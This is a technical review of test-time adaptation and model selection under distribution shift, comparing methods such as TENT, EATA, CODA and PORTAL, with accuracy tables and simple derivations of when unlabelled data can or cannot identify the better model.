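In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran three adaptation methods on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. They started each condition with a fresh copy of the source model, used batches of 200 images and kept the same learning rate throughout. The table shows the average percent accuracy over the 15 corruption types.

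| Level | Unadapted | Recomputed statistics | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 79.7 |

TENT's gain over the unadapted model grew from 4 points at level 1 to almost 25 at level 5. In the hardest condition, impulse noise at level 5, TENT raised accuracy from 27.1 to 67.0 percent.

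Adaptation lowered accuracy in a few mild conditions, 6 of the 75 for TENT and 7 for each of the other two methods. All three methods did worse than the unadapted model on brightness changes at levels 1 to 3 and on the mildest fog, contrast and defocus blur, and the other two also did worse on fog at level 2. The unadapted model was already right on at least 90 percent of those images. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for TENT on the mildest brightness change, so always choosing TENT would rarely have lowered accuracy much here. Harm was more common in Jhawar and Wang's CIFAR-100-C tests, where not adapting was the best option in half of the conditions.

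EATA's accuracy differed from that of recomputed statistics by only 0.09 points on average, so its training step had almost no effect, probably because of one setting. EATA skips images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier predictions, and Guha Majumdar and Saha set the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.05. If that average covers ten classes evenly, every prediction has a similarity of at least $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with it, so the filter rejects every image. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, so confident predictions can pass. A user who borrowed this setting from a dataset with many classes could disable the training step without noticing.

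Guha Majumdar and Saha did not test selection criteria, but their averages can be used to estimate the effect of one known bias. Plain source validation ranks the unadapted model above TENT if TENT lowers source accuracy even slightly. Choosing the unadapted model for that reason would lose 4 points at level 1 and 25 at level 5. Choosing the wrong one of the three adapted models would lose at most half a point at level 1 and 1.9 points at level 5.

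How the criteria's own accuracy changes with the corruption level is less clear. Lee and colleagues tested AETTA only at level 5, the highest, and Kim and colleagues also used only that level, so their estimation errors may not carry over to milder corruption. The difficulty of estimation also depends on more than the level. For the same Gaussian noise, ALine's error fell from 10.8 points to 2.3 once TENT had adapted the models.

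### Large shifts that do little harm

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, studied models that forecast road traffic, including two large pretrained ones, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. They compared nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends or from peak to off-peak hours, across three datasets. They measured a shift's size mainly by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the readings in one set would have to move to match those in the other.

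On seven of the nine shifts, neither pretrained model lost accuracy. The table shows three cases in which the size of the shift, the loss of accuracy and the difficulty of selection did not rise together. The last column is Kendall's rank correlation between the models' orderings before and after the shift.

| Shift | Size within its dataset | Change in Chronos-2's error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
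| LargeST-SD, weekdays to weekends | smallest of three | +28.6% | 0.33 |
| LargeST-SD, peak to off-peak hours | largest of three | -33.7% | 0.87 |
| METR-LA, to sensors in another area | middle of three | +18.7% | 1.00 |

On METR-LA, the pretrained models became much less accurate, but the model that was best before the shift was still the best afterwards. On the LargeST-SD weekends, five of the fifteen pairs of models reversed order, and Chronos-2 fell from second to fifth out of six. A plain historical average beat both pretrained models.

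Normalisation helps explain why size was such a poor guide. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean $m$ of the recent readings, divides by their standard deviation $s$, makes its forecast and then reverses the two steps. If every reading $x$ becomes $ax + b$, with $a > 0$, the mean becomes $am + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$. The network's input is then

$$\frac{(ax+b) - (am+b)}{as} = \frac{x-m}{s},$$

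which is what it was before. Adding a constant $b$ to all the traffic, past and future, therefore moves the forecasts by $b$ and leaves their error unchanged, while the Wasserstein distance grows to $|b|$.

Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics should have a similar effect inside an image network. If a corruption only rescales a feature and adds a constant, the new mean and variance remove the change, however large it is. A smaller shift that changes how features relate to one another could do more damage.

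Nine shifts are too few to say much about how shift size relates to loss in general. The correlation was -0.47 (p = 0.20), and it vanished when Bishi and colleagues measured each model against the historical average. Their evidence suggests only that size didn't predict loss in these data, not that large shifts are safe.

They also tried test-time adaptation on the LargeST-SD weekends. Their adapter took one training step on each window of recent readings and cut the loss on held-out weekdays by 13.1 percent. On weekends it raised the loss by 8.3 percent, and the average error rose from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles per 15 minutes. A user validating on weekdays would have chosen the adapted model and had worse weekend predictions, even though this was the smallest shift in the dataset. Choosing a model separately for weekdays and weekends reduced the weekend error to 21.6, but this required past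 weekend readings for validation.

### Why the best model now can be the worst later

On a stream, each update starts from the last, so choosing a model for one batch also changes the models available for every later batch. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined the consequences with TTAB, a benchmark of ten adaptation methods. The table shows TENT's accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, for different learning rates and numbers of updates per batch.

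| Learning rate | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| 0.001 | 69.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| 0.005 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 33.7 |
| 0.01 | 66.7 | 62.3 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 30.5 |
| 0.05 | 26.7 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 14.5 | 19.4 |

The best and worst settings differ by 59 points of accuracy on a single corruption. The learning rate and the number of steps also interact. Going from one step to five raises accuracy by 4 points at a learning rate of 0.001 but lowers it by almost 40 at 0.005. A user who tuned the learning rate first and then the number of steps could easily miss the best combination. SHOT was even more sensitive, with accuracies ranging from 9.7 to 74.1 percent.

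Zhao and colleagues then used the true labels to choose among adapted models. For each batch, they ran up to 50 updates, kept the version that was most accurate on that batch, and started the next batch from it. With SHOT, accuracy improved over the first several batches and then dropped quickly. TENT had the same problem.

The labels measured only how well each version did on the current batch. Suppose one version gets 70 percent right on this batch and would do the same on later ones, while another, after many more updates, gets 74 percent now but would get 60 percent later. Selecting by these labels picks the second. The next round then starts from that model, so every option in it is a further update of the same damaged weights, and the first version is no longer available.

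Oracle selection gives an upper bound for choices from the same pool on a fixed test set, but not necessarily on a stream, where an oracle that chooses batch by batch can do worse than one that keeps a single configuration throughout. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a search over learning rates and step limits, judged by accuracy over the full stream. They also reported episodic results, where a bad choice can't carry over to later batches.

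Even with these generous choices, continual adaptation could reduce error or greatly increase it. Carrying updates forward lowered TENT's error on ImageNet-C from 70.3 to 61.9 percent but raised MEMO's from 81.3 to 99.4 percent. In some tests, the order and mix of classes mattered more than corruption. On a stream of uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images with strongly skewed classes, the unadapted model had an error of 7.8 percent, while continually adapted TENT had an error of 76.3 percent.

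A short stream can make a setting look safer than it is. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran their three methods through 256 batches at level 5 without resetting and found no collapse. TENT improved from 74.4 to 76.4 percent when Gaussian noise appeared a second time. But only two of the six corruptions repeated before the stream ended. About half of TENT's settings failed on Cygert and colleagues' long CIFAR-100-C stream.

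### Raising an alarm without labels

No early choice can be guaranteed to last, so the user has to keep checking the model. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor helps because it limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole stream, however often the user checks.

The monitor uses the share of uncertain predictions to bound the running error from below. The running error is the average error of all the model versions used so far, and a prediction's uncertainty is one minus its highest class probability. The bound comes from limited samples, so the monitor also has to allow for chance. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is reliable at one moment fixed in advance, but a user who recomputes it after thousands of batches will probably see it fail at some point. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, are all correct at once. Let $L_t$ be the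 lower limit for the running error at batch $t$, $U$ an upper limit for the source error and $\epsilon$ the increase in error that the user will tolerate. The alarm sounds when

$$L_t > U + \epsilon.$$

If the running error has never gone above the source error plus $\epsilon$, the alarm can sound only if $L_t$ was too high at some batch or $U$ was too low. Schirmer and colleagues allowed a probability of 17.5 percent for the first and 2.5 percent for the second, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20 percent.

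This guarantee assumes that target inputs arrive independently, which rules out video and streams sorted by class. It also assumes that uncertainty still separates right from wrong predictions on the target. In the experiments, the second condition held most of the time for adapted models, but it failed throughout the stream for the unadapted model on ImageNet images with level 5 noise. A user deciding whether to go back to the source model therefore can't rely on the guarantee for that model.

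To test a growing shift, Schirmer and colleagues gradually increased Gaussian noise from none to level 5. TENT stayed within the limit longer than the unadapted model but eventually crossed it too. The monitor raised an alarm soon after a version that used true labels did. Using average uncertainty directly as the error estimate missed the problem in three of four tests. When the noise was at level 5 from the start, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches for every adaptation method tested.

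Failures late in a long stream take longer to detect, because the running error averages over every batch since the start. Suppose the source error is 20 percent on 1,000 labelled examples. The paper's formula adds 6 points for sampling error, and a tolerance of 5 points puts the limit at about 31 percent. If the model's error is 20 percent for 200 batches and then jumps to 90 percent, the running error takes another 38 batches to reach the limit. After 2,000 batches at 20 percent, it takes 377. The user could restart the monitor periodically, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

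The monitor also tracks one model at a time and doesn't rank candidates. A user who ran it on twenty candidates could expect up to four false alarms at these settings.

### Resetting part of the model

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* presents a rule that repairs the model without waiting for proof of failure. For each batch, the user averages the model's class scores over all the images, converts the averages into probabilities $\hat{p}_c$ and computes the concentration

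$$C_t = \sum_c \hat{p}_c \log \hat{p}_c.$$

This is the negative entropy, so it rises toward zero as one class dominates. The user resets the model when $C_t$ rises above its running average $\bar{C}_{t-1}$. Unlike AETTA's correction, this running average adjusts to data whose classes are always uneven.

The size of the jump determines how much of the model goes back to its source weights:

$$\text{share of layers reset} = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(C_t - \bar{C}_{t-1}).$$

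Here $r_0$ is the minimum share and $\lambda_r$ controls how quickly it grows. The reset begins with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong pseudo-labels tends to appear first. A penalty then pulls important weights back towards their average values from earlier in the stream, so the model recovers some of what it had learned.

The table shows percent accuracy on long streams in which one ImageNet corruption gradually fades into another. ETA is EATA without its weight penalty.

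| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA, never reset | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, full reset every 1,000 batches | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA, adaptive partial reset | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

Without resets, ETA beat the unadapted model by 9 points on the easy streams and 2 on the medium ones, but did worse than the unadapted model on the hard ones. Fixed resets corrected this, and adaptive resets helped further.

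Fixed resets can also come at the wrong time. In a version of the hard stream where each corruption lasted a random period, fixed resets lowered the accuracy of another method, ROID, from 16.5 to 16.0 percent, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6 percent.

The rule triggers readily because any steady rise puts the concentration above its average. This helped in one test, where lowering the threshold caused more unnecessary resets but improved accuracy. Full resets triggered by AETTA had lowered the accuracy of some stable methods by 5 or 6 points, but a partial reset throws away less. Replacing partial resets with full ones in ROID lowered accuracy on a hard stream from 21.4 to 16.0 percent.

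The researchers chose the rule's several settings on a small held-out part of the hard streams. They then used the same values on every dataset, which is reassuring, but a user with a very different stream would again have to choose settings without labels.

### Testing each update before keeping it

A reset undoes damage after it happens, whereas Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, test each update first. They work with language models that keep training on the text they process, including the models' own output.

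Over streams of 128,000 tokens (pieces of words), models that kept the updates from their own generated text were much worse at predicting human writing than the same models when they discarded those updates. Loss was 3.0 nats (units based on natural logarithms) higher for the 125M model and 6.0 nats higher for the 760M model.

Their remedy, Settlement, computes an update $\delta$ to the weights $W$ and compares the loss with and without it on a separate passage $q$ of human-written text. The model keeps the update only if

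$$L(q; W) - L(q; W + \delta) \geq 0.$$

The test uses the weights after all earlier accepted updates, because updates that are harmless separately can do damage together. On self-written text, the smaller model kept only 22 of 936 updates and the larger one 18 of 312. For both, the final loss was within 0.07 nats of the loss without self-written updates. On a stream of human writing, the smaller model kept 89 of 113 updates and still learned from them. Resetting every eight chunks of text also prevented most of the damage but preserved only 44 percent of the benefit of learning from human writing.

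Luo and colleagues also measured the effect of single updates. After a long run of updates on self-written text, one more update lowered the loss on the text it was trained on by 0.035 nats but raised the loss on the next human passage by 0.038 nats. The per-batch oracle in TTAB failed in a similar way, because its success on the current data hid the harm to later predictions.

The problem is partly specific to language models that write their own training text. When a frozen copy wrote the text instead, more than 98 percent of the damage disappeared. An image classifier supplies its own pseudo-labels but doesn't create the next image. The remedy is also easier to use on text, because the next word in a human-written passage already serves as a label. For images, the user would have to test each update on labelled source data, and plain source validation would tend to reject updates that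 help on the target but slightly lower source accuracy.

### When predictions have a deadline

This checking takes time, and *Tempora* measures how deadlines change the ranking of adaptation methods, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. In the first kind of test, batches arrive at fixed intervals and the model misses any that arrive while it is busy. In the second, a prediction loses value the longer it takes. In the third, the user has a fixed total time for adaptation and must freeze the model when that time runs out.

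For the first kind, a method's usefulness is the share of batches it handles times its accuracy on them. The table shows the strictest case, in which batches arrive about as fast as the unadapted model can process them. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Batches handled | Accuracy on those batches | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 100.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Recomputed statistics | 97.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
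| ETA | 41.0 | 45.6 | 18.7 |
| CMF | 25.1 | 46.0 | 11.5 |

CMF, which mixes source weights back into the adapted model, was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions when time was unlimited, but it came first in only 29 of 240 tests with time limits. ETA never came first without a limit but did so in 103 of the 240 timed tests. The rank correlation between the usual ordering and the timed one was -0.19 in the strictest case above and 0.97 when batches arrived a quarter as often.

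With one second of adaptation time per corruption, five of the six methods that train on the target fell to 0.1 percent accuracy once the model was frozen. Their normalisation statistics had not yet settled. A version of SHOT that kept the source statistics stayed at 32.2 percent. A user who stops adapting to save time should therefore test the frozen model, since its accuracy can differ greatly from its accuracy during adaptation.

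These tests used level 5 corruption, default settings and a reset between corruptions, so they don't show how deadlines affect the choice of settings or results on long streams. They also left out the time selection takes. On the graphics card used, an ordinary pass over a batch took 39 milliseconds. AETTA's eleven passes would take about 425 milliseconds if run one after another, and in the strictest case the model would miss roughly the next ten batches each time AETTA ran. Entropy needs no extra pass, so a user with a tight deadline may be tempted to use it, although it is the score most likely to favour a collapsed model.

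## What unlabelled data cannot decide, and what a few labels add

A better score would fix some selection failures, but others are unavoidable because nothing in the unlabelled data shows which candidate is better.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

Jhawar and Wang prove this with a short argument. They define a world as the target inputs, their true labels and the order in which the inputs arrive. They assume that the user chooses from a fixed pool of candidates using only unlabelled evidence, and that two possible worlds produce this evidence with the same probabilities but have different best candidates.

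Suppose candidates A and B disagree on 10 percent of the target inputs. A is right on all of these contested inputs in world 1, and B is right on all of them in world 2. The inputs and predictions are the same in both worlds, so the user's criterion picks A with the same probability $p$ in each. The expected regret is $10(1-p)$ points in world 1 and $10p$ points in world 2, which averages 5 points for any $p$. For example, always picking A gives regrets of 0 and 10, and tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 5 in each world.

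More generally, if the two worlds are equally likely and every wrong choice raises the error by at least $\Delta$, the average regret is at least $\Delta/2$. Jhawar and Wang give an example in which the unadapted model has an error of 56.25 percent and the adapted model 25 percent in one world, while in the other world the errors are 21 and 52.75 percent. Any selector then has an average regret of at least 15.6 percentage points.

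More unlabelled data doesn't help, because both worlds would produce the same data. When the worlds differ only in their labels, this argument applies to scores computed before or after adaptation, because the candidates and their outputs are the same in both. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a related result. Without restrictions on the classifier, the user can determine its target accuracy only under assumptions that fix the probability of each label given a target input. No estimator therefore works for every kind of shift.

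Two real worlds will rarely produce exactly the same evidence. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any event in the evidence. The average regret is then at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}).$$

With a distance of 0.2, the 5 points in the example become 4.

Jhawar and Wang also prove when selection is possible. If one candidate is the best, or ties for best, in every world that could have produced the evidence, the user can safely pick it without knowing which world is real. For example, if there are two classes and the user has good reason to think that A is right on between 55 and 90 percent of the contested inputs, A's lead could be anywhere from 1 to 8 points, but A wins in every case.

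### When better evidence would help

Sometimes the unlabelled data contain the answer, but the user's summary leaves it out. Jhawar and Wang show this with two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions centred on -2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The source model has its threshold at zero. A simple adaptation method moves the threshold to the average of the target inputs.

Suppose the target average is 1. This could mean that all the inputs have moved up by 1, or that 75 percent of them now belong to the upper class. With unlimited data, the formulas give these error rates:

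| What changed | Threshold left at zero (%) | Threshold moved to 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs moved up by 1 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| The upper class became more common | 2.3 | 11.9 |

The average alone can't distinguish these cases, but a histogram of the inputs could, because its two humps are equally large in the first case and unequal in the second.

Batch size matters as well, because the user has to estimate the average. For large batches of $n$ inputs, moving the threshold helps only if the inputs have moved by more than about $\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.22 for a batch of 100. In a subset of the CIFAR-100-C tests, which used real models, cutting the batch from 200 images to 20 changed the best option half the time.

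The order of the images can matter just as much. Jhawar and Wang compared pairs of streams that contained the same images, in random order in one stream and with related images close together in the other. The best of five options changed in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126. A summary that ignores order is essentially the same for both streams in a pair, so a selector that relies on it cannot respond to the change.

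The table shows regret, in points, on CIFAR-100-C for selectors trained on labelled results from other conditions. The middle column covers 82 pairs with strong reversals. MORPHEUS, a method from Danilowski and colleagues, predicts accuracy from the source model's outputs.

| Selector | All 675 conditions | Strong reversals | Randomised streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapting | 4.98 | – | – |
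| MORPHEUS, entropy | 4.14 | 6.19 | – |
| MORPHEUS, geometric features | 1.17 | 2.87 | 0.21 |
| Summary that includes order | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Adding information about order removed most of the regret in streams built to make order matter, but gave no advantage in randomised streams. On DomainNet-126, adding eleven numbers that describe how the source model's outputs changed along the stream cut regret from 1.93 points to 0.03. However, this task was easy because the selector mainly had to recognise whether a stream grouped related images. Not adapting was best in every stream that did, and the ROID method was best in nearly all the others.

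### The assumption behind each criterion

When two possible target distributions differ only in their labels, no summary of the unlabelled data can tell them apart, so the user has to rule one out by assumption. Each family of criteria does this differently.

| Criterion | Assumption | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted source validation | An input has the same label probabilities in source and target | Customer records after a database fault |
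| Plain source validation | Source and target accuracy rise together | Camelyon17 before adaptation |
| Average confidence, disagreement between retrained networks, AETTA | Calibration on the target | Models that had become overconfident |
| EnsV | The candidates' mistakes are mostly independent | Example pool with three collapsed models |
| Disagreement critic | The true labels are no worse for the candidate than the critic's guesses | Entity13 |

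In the example with A and B, reweighting gives more weight to labelled source inputs that resemble the contested ones. If A is right on those source inputs, we can rule out world 2 by assuming that the label rule also holds in the target domain. The target data can't confirm that assumption.

EnsV assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) made the same assumption earlier, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, and added logical constraints between classes. If separate classifiers label one animal as both a cat and a dog, the user knows without a label that at least one of them is wrong. On four datasets, their accuracy estimates came within a few percent of the true values. Constraints help only when a mistake breaks one, and an ordinary classifier that picks a single class per image can't contradict itself in this way.

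### Are such worlds realistic?

One objection is that real shifts don't choose labels adversarially. The 5-point average assumes that the two worlds are equally likely. If world 1 has a probability of 90 percent, always picking A has an expected regret of only 1 point. Much of the benchmark evidence supports this objection. Selecting by source accuracy lost 1.7 points on average in the tests by Cygert and colleagues, and even a selector that ignored order lost very little on the randomised streams above.

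But ambiguous shifts can occur without an adversary. In tests by Leest and colleagues, a change in customers' habits and a database fault looked similar in the records but needed different corrections. On Camelyon17, a change of hospital was enough to make agreement rank unadapted models in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Low average regret across benchmarks also gives limited assurance to a hospital with only one target.

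The reply is therefore a good reason to use label-free selection when a wrong choice would lose little accuracy. The loss can't exceed the rate at which two candidates disagree, so the user can sometimes confirm without labels that it would be small. When the possible loss is large, getting labels is better than making a stronger assumption. In the example, one label on an input where the candidates disagree would show which world is real.

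### How many labels a choice needs

Most choices are less clear-cut. Suppose A is right on 60 percent of the contested inputs and B on the other 40 percent. The user labels $n$ contested inputs at random and picks the candidate that is right more often. The number of labels that favour A has a mean of $0.6n$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.24n}$. To pick A with about 95 percent probability, the mean must exceed $n/2$ by 1.645 standard deviations:

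$$0.1n = 1.645\sqrt{0.24n}, \qquad n \approx 65.$$

Only one in ten target inputs is contested, so a user who labels inputs at random from the whole target needs about 650 labels to reach the same confidence.

| Contested inputs A gets right (%) | A's lead in accuracy (points) | Labels on contested inputs | Labels on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 | 15 | 150 |
| 60 | 2 | 65 | 650 |
| 52 | 0.4 | 1,700 | 17,000 |

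The choices that need the most labels also matter least. In the middle row, tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 point, and choosing with 65 labels reduces it to 0.1 points. With more than two classes, both candidates can be wrong on a contested input, and then its label doesn't help the user choose between them. If this happens on half the contested inputs, the user needs twice as many labels.

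*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* makes a similar calculation for two candidates, using real predictions on CIFAR-10-C. The first, BN+flip, recomputes the normalisation statistics and averages its outputs for each image and its mirror image. The second averages the class scores from four runs of the same network, with and without the recomputed statistics and with and without the mirror images. On brightness changes and JPEG compression, choosing with 75 random labels left a 24 to 38 percent chance of picking the worse candidate, and 300 labels left a 2 to 16 percent chance. On Gaussian noise, the chance was about 2 percent with only 75 labels. This helps explain why choosing with 100 random labels sometimes missed the best model in the tests by Cygert and colleagues, and why the small sets of clinical labels gave mixed results.

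### CODA

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* proposes CODA, a method for choosing which inputs to label when there are many candidate models, because simply labelling the inputs on which two of them disagree isn't enough.

1. The user gives each input a consensus label in the same way as EnsV.
2. By comparing each candidate with the consensus, the user estimates its confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each prediction for each true class. CODA treats this as a weak starting belief and combines it with a default of 50 percent accuracy on every class.
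3. From these matrices and their uncertainty, the user computes the probability that each candidate is the best.
4. For every unlabelled input, the user works out how much its label would reduce the entropy of those probabilities on average. A person then labels the input with the largest expected reduction.
5. The new label updates every candidate's matrix, and the process returns to step 3.

The paper tested CODA on 26 tasks with between 9 and 240 candidate models each. CODA found a model within 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on more than half the tasks, and with fewer than 100 on more than 80 percent. It had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 tasks, and needed more than 70 percent fewer labels than the previous leading method to find the best model.

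Much of this advantage comes from the consensus. The table adds CODA's starting belief to the earlier label-free comparison on the twelve DomainNet-126 shifts, with regret in points.

| Criterion | Average | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| CODA's starting belief | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| EnsV | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Source validation | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Entropy | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 17.5 | 49.3 |

On ten other tasks, where the candidates supplied only predicted classes, CODA's starting belief and EnsV had almost identical regret.

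The next table shows what labels added. CivilComments asks whether online comments are toxic, and CoLA whether sentences are grammatical.

| Task | CODA, no labels | CODA, 50 labels | Random, 50 labels | CODA, 100 labels | Random, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet-126, average | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| iWildCam | 6.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 11.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
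| CivilComments | 4.7 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| CoLA | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 56.0 | 2.9 |

On DomainNet-126, the first 50 labels hardly changed CODA's average regret, and selecting a model with 100 random labels did worse than using CODA's starting belief, which requires no labels. Labels mattered much more on Camelyon17, where the consensus was misleading, and random labels corrected it just as well as the ones CODA selected.

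CODA failed badly on CoLA. After about 70 labels, it switched to a model that gives every sentence the same answer, because it had overestimated how balanced the classes were. This is a particular danger with adapted models, since collapsed ones also give every input the same answer. A user can guard against it by checking the chosen model on a small random sample of labelled examples set aside for this purpose.

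*AgentSSL* (2026), a later benchmark of how well AI agents use unlabelled data when they build models, also supports random labelling. It compared random sampling with CODA and three other ways of choosing which inputs to label. With 25 labels or fewer, these approaches had much lower regret than label-free criteria, and random sampling had the lowest average regret on the benchmark's baseline tasks.

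### PORTAL and when to stop

CODA works on a fixed collection of inputs. PORTAL, the method in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, chooses again for every batch and also decides when to stop labelling.

PORTAL groups the inputs in a batch by the classes that the candidates predict. If three candidates predict cat, cat and dog for two images, those images go in the same group. Labels give an estimate of how common each true class is within a group. A candidate's estimated accuracy is then

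$$\sum_{\text{groups}} (\text{share of inputs in the group}) \times (\text{estimated frequency of the class it predicts}).$$

One label therefore updates the estimates for every candidate, but labels from a group where all candidates agree can't change their ranking. The next label goes to the group where it is expected to improve the choice most.

PORTAL stops labelling when no rival can catch up with the leading candidate, even if every remaining label favours that rival. Suppose two candidates disagree on one group with two possible classes. Five labels have favoured A, two have favoured B, and the budget allows two more. B can reach four at most, so the user stops and deploys A. If every split between A and B was equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is better is only about 86 percent, but the remaining labels couldn't have changed the decision. PORTAL also stops when an upper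 bound on the expected gain in accuracy falls below the price of another label.

On PACS, this rule used 140 labels per stream and reached 59.35 percent accuracy, while waiting for high confidence used 393 labels and reached 59.39 percent. PORTAL was most useful when a normally good method failed. On a PACS stream sorted by class, BN+flip had 22.6 percent accuracy and the unadapted model had 50.9 percent. PORTAL reached 51.3 percent by choosing a candidate for each batch.

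Selection added nothing where one method was reliably good. On CIFAR-10-C, PORTAL reached 79.26 percent using 612 labels, while always using BN+flip reached 79.65 percent without any. However, the user would have had to know in advance that BN+flip was safe.

Labels from earlier batches can also become out of date. In a simulated stream, *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* swapped the frequencies of two true classes halfway through and left all the predictions unchanged, which created the two-world problem within a single stream. PORTAL relied on its old labels, requested no new ones, and had 22.5 percent accuracy after the swap, compared with 72.2 percent on a stream without a swap. Reducing the weight of old labels by 10 percent per batch raised accuracy after the swap to 67.7 percent. This required about three labels per batch, as it did on the stable stream, where they brought no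 benefit. Requesting one checking label per batch without reducing the weight of the old ones raised accuracy to only 27.2 percent, because the old labels still outweighed the new.

### When to ask for labels along a stream

Labels can also train the model, and this sometimes matters more than choosing well. When PORTAL also used its 393 labels per stream to train a new final correction to the class scores, accuracy on PACS rose to 72.6 percent, about 13 points above BN+flip.

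*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) studies when to request such training labels if the user can't provide one for every batch. Its method counts the confident predictions in each batch and requests a label when the count is high compared with recent batches. It becomes less selective when it has used fewer labels than planned by that point. The user labels the image in the chosen batch whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly changing average of the model.

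The table shows the error on a continual ImageNet-C stream at level 5. EATTA and HILTTA are earlier methods that also train on target labels.

| Method | Labels per batch of 64 | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0 | 56.9 |
| EATTA, labels spread evenly | 0.5 | 55.6 |
| WISE-ATTA's choice of image, labels spread evenly | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2 |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6 |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3 |
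| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7 |

With one label for every two batches, better choices of which image to label and when to label each lowered the error by 0.7 points. The first few labels helped most. On ImageNet-R, going from no labels to one for every five batches cut a ResNet-50's error from 58.0 to 53.9 percent, and labelling more than three batches in five brought little further gain. The rule for when to label assumes that confident predictions indicate stable adaptation, which is wrong for a collapsing model.

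Huzaifa and colleagues also tested labels that arrive late. When labels came 200 batches late, a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R rose only from 52.3 to 54.6 percent, but a vision transformer's error on sketches rose from 58.0 to 93.0 percent. Late labels are less risky when the user only compares candidates with them, because the labels then don't change any weights. If the user has saved each candidate's predictions, a late label still shows which candidates were right on that image, although a candidate that has kept adapting may now predict something else.
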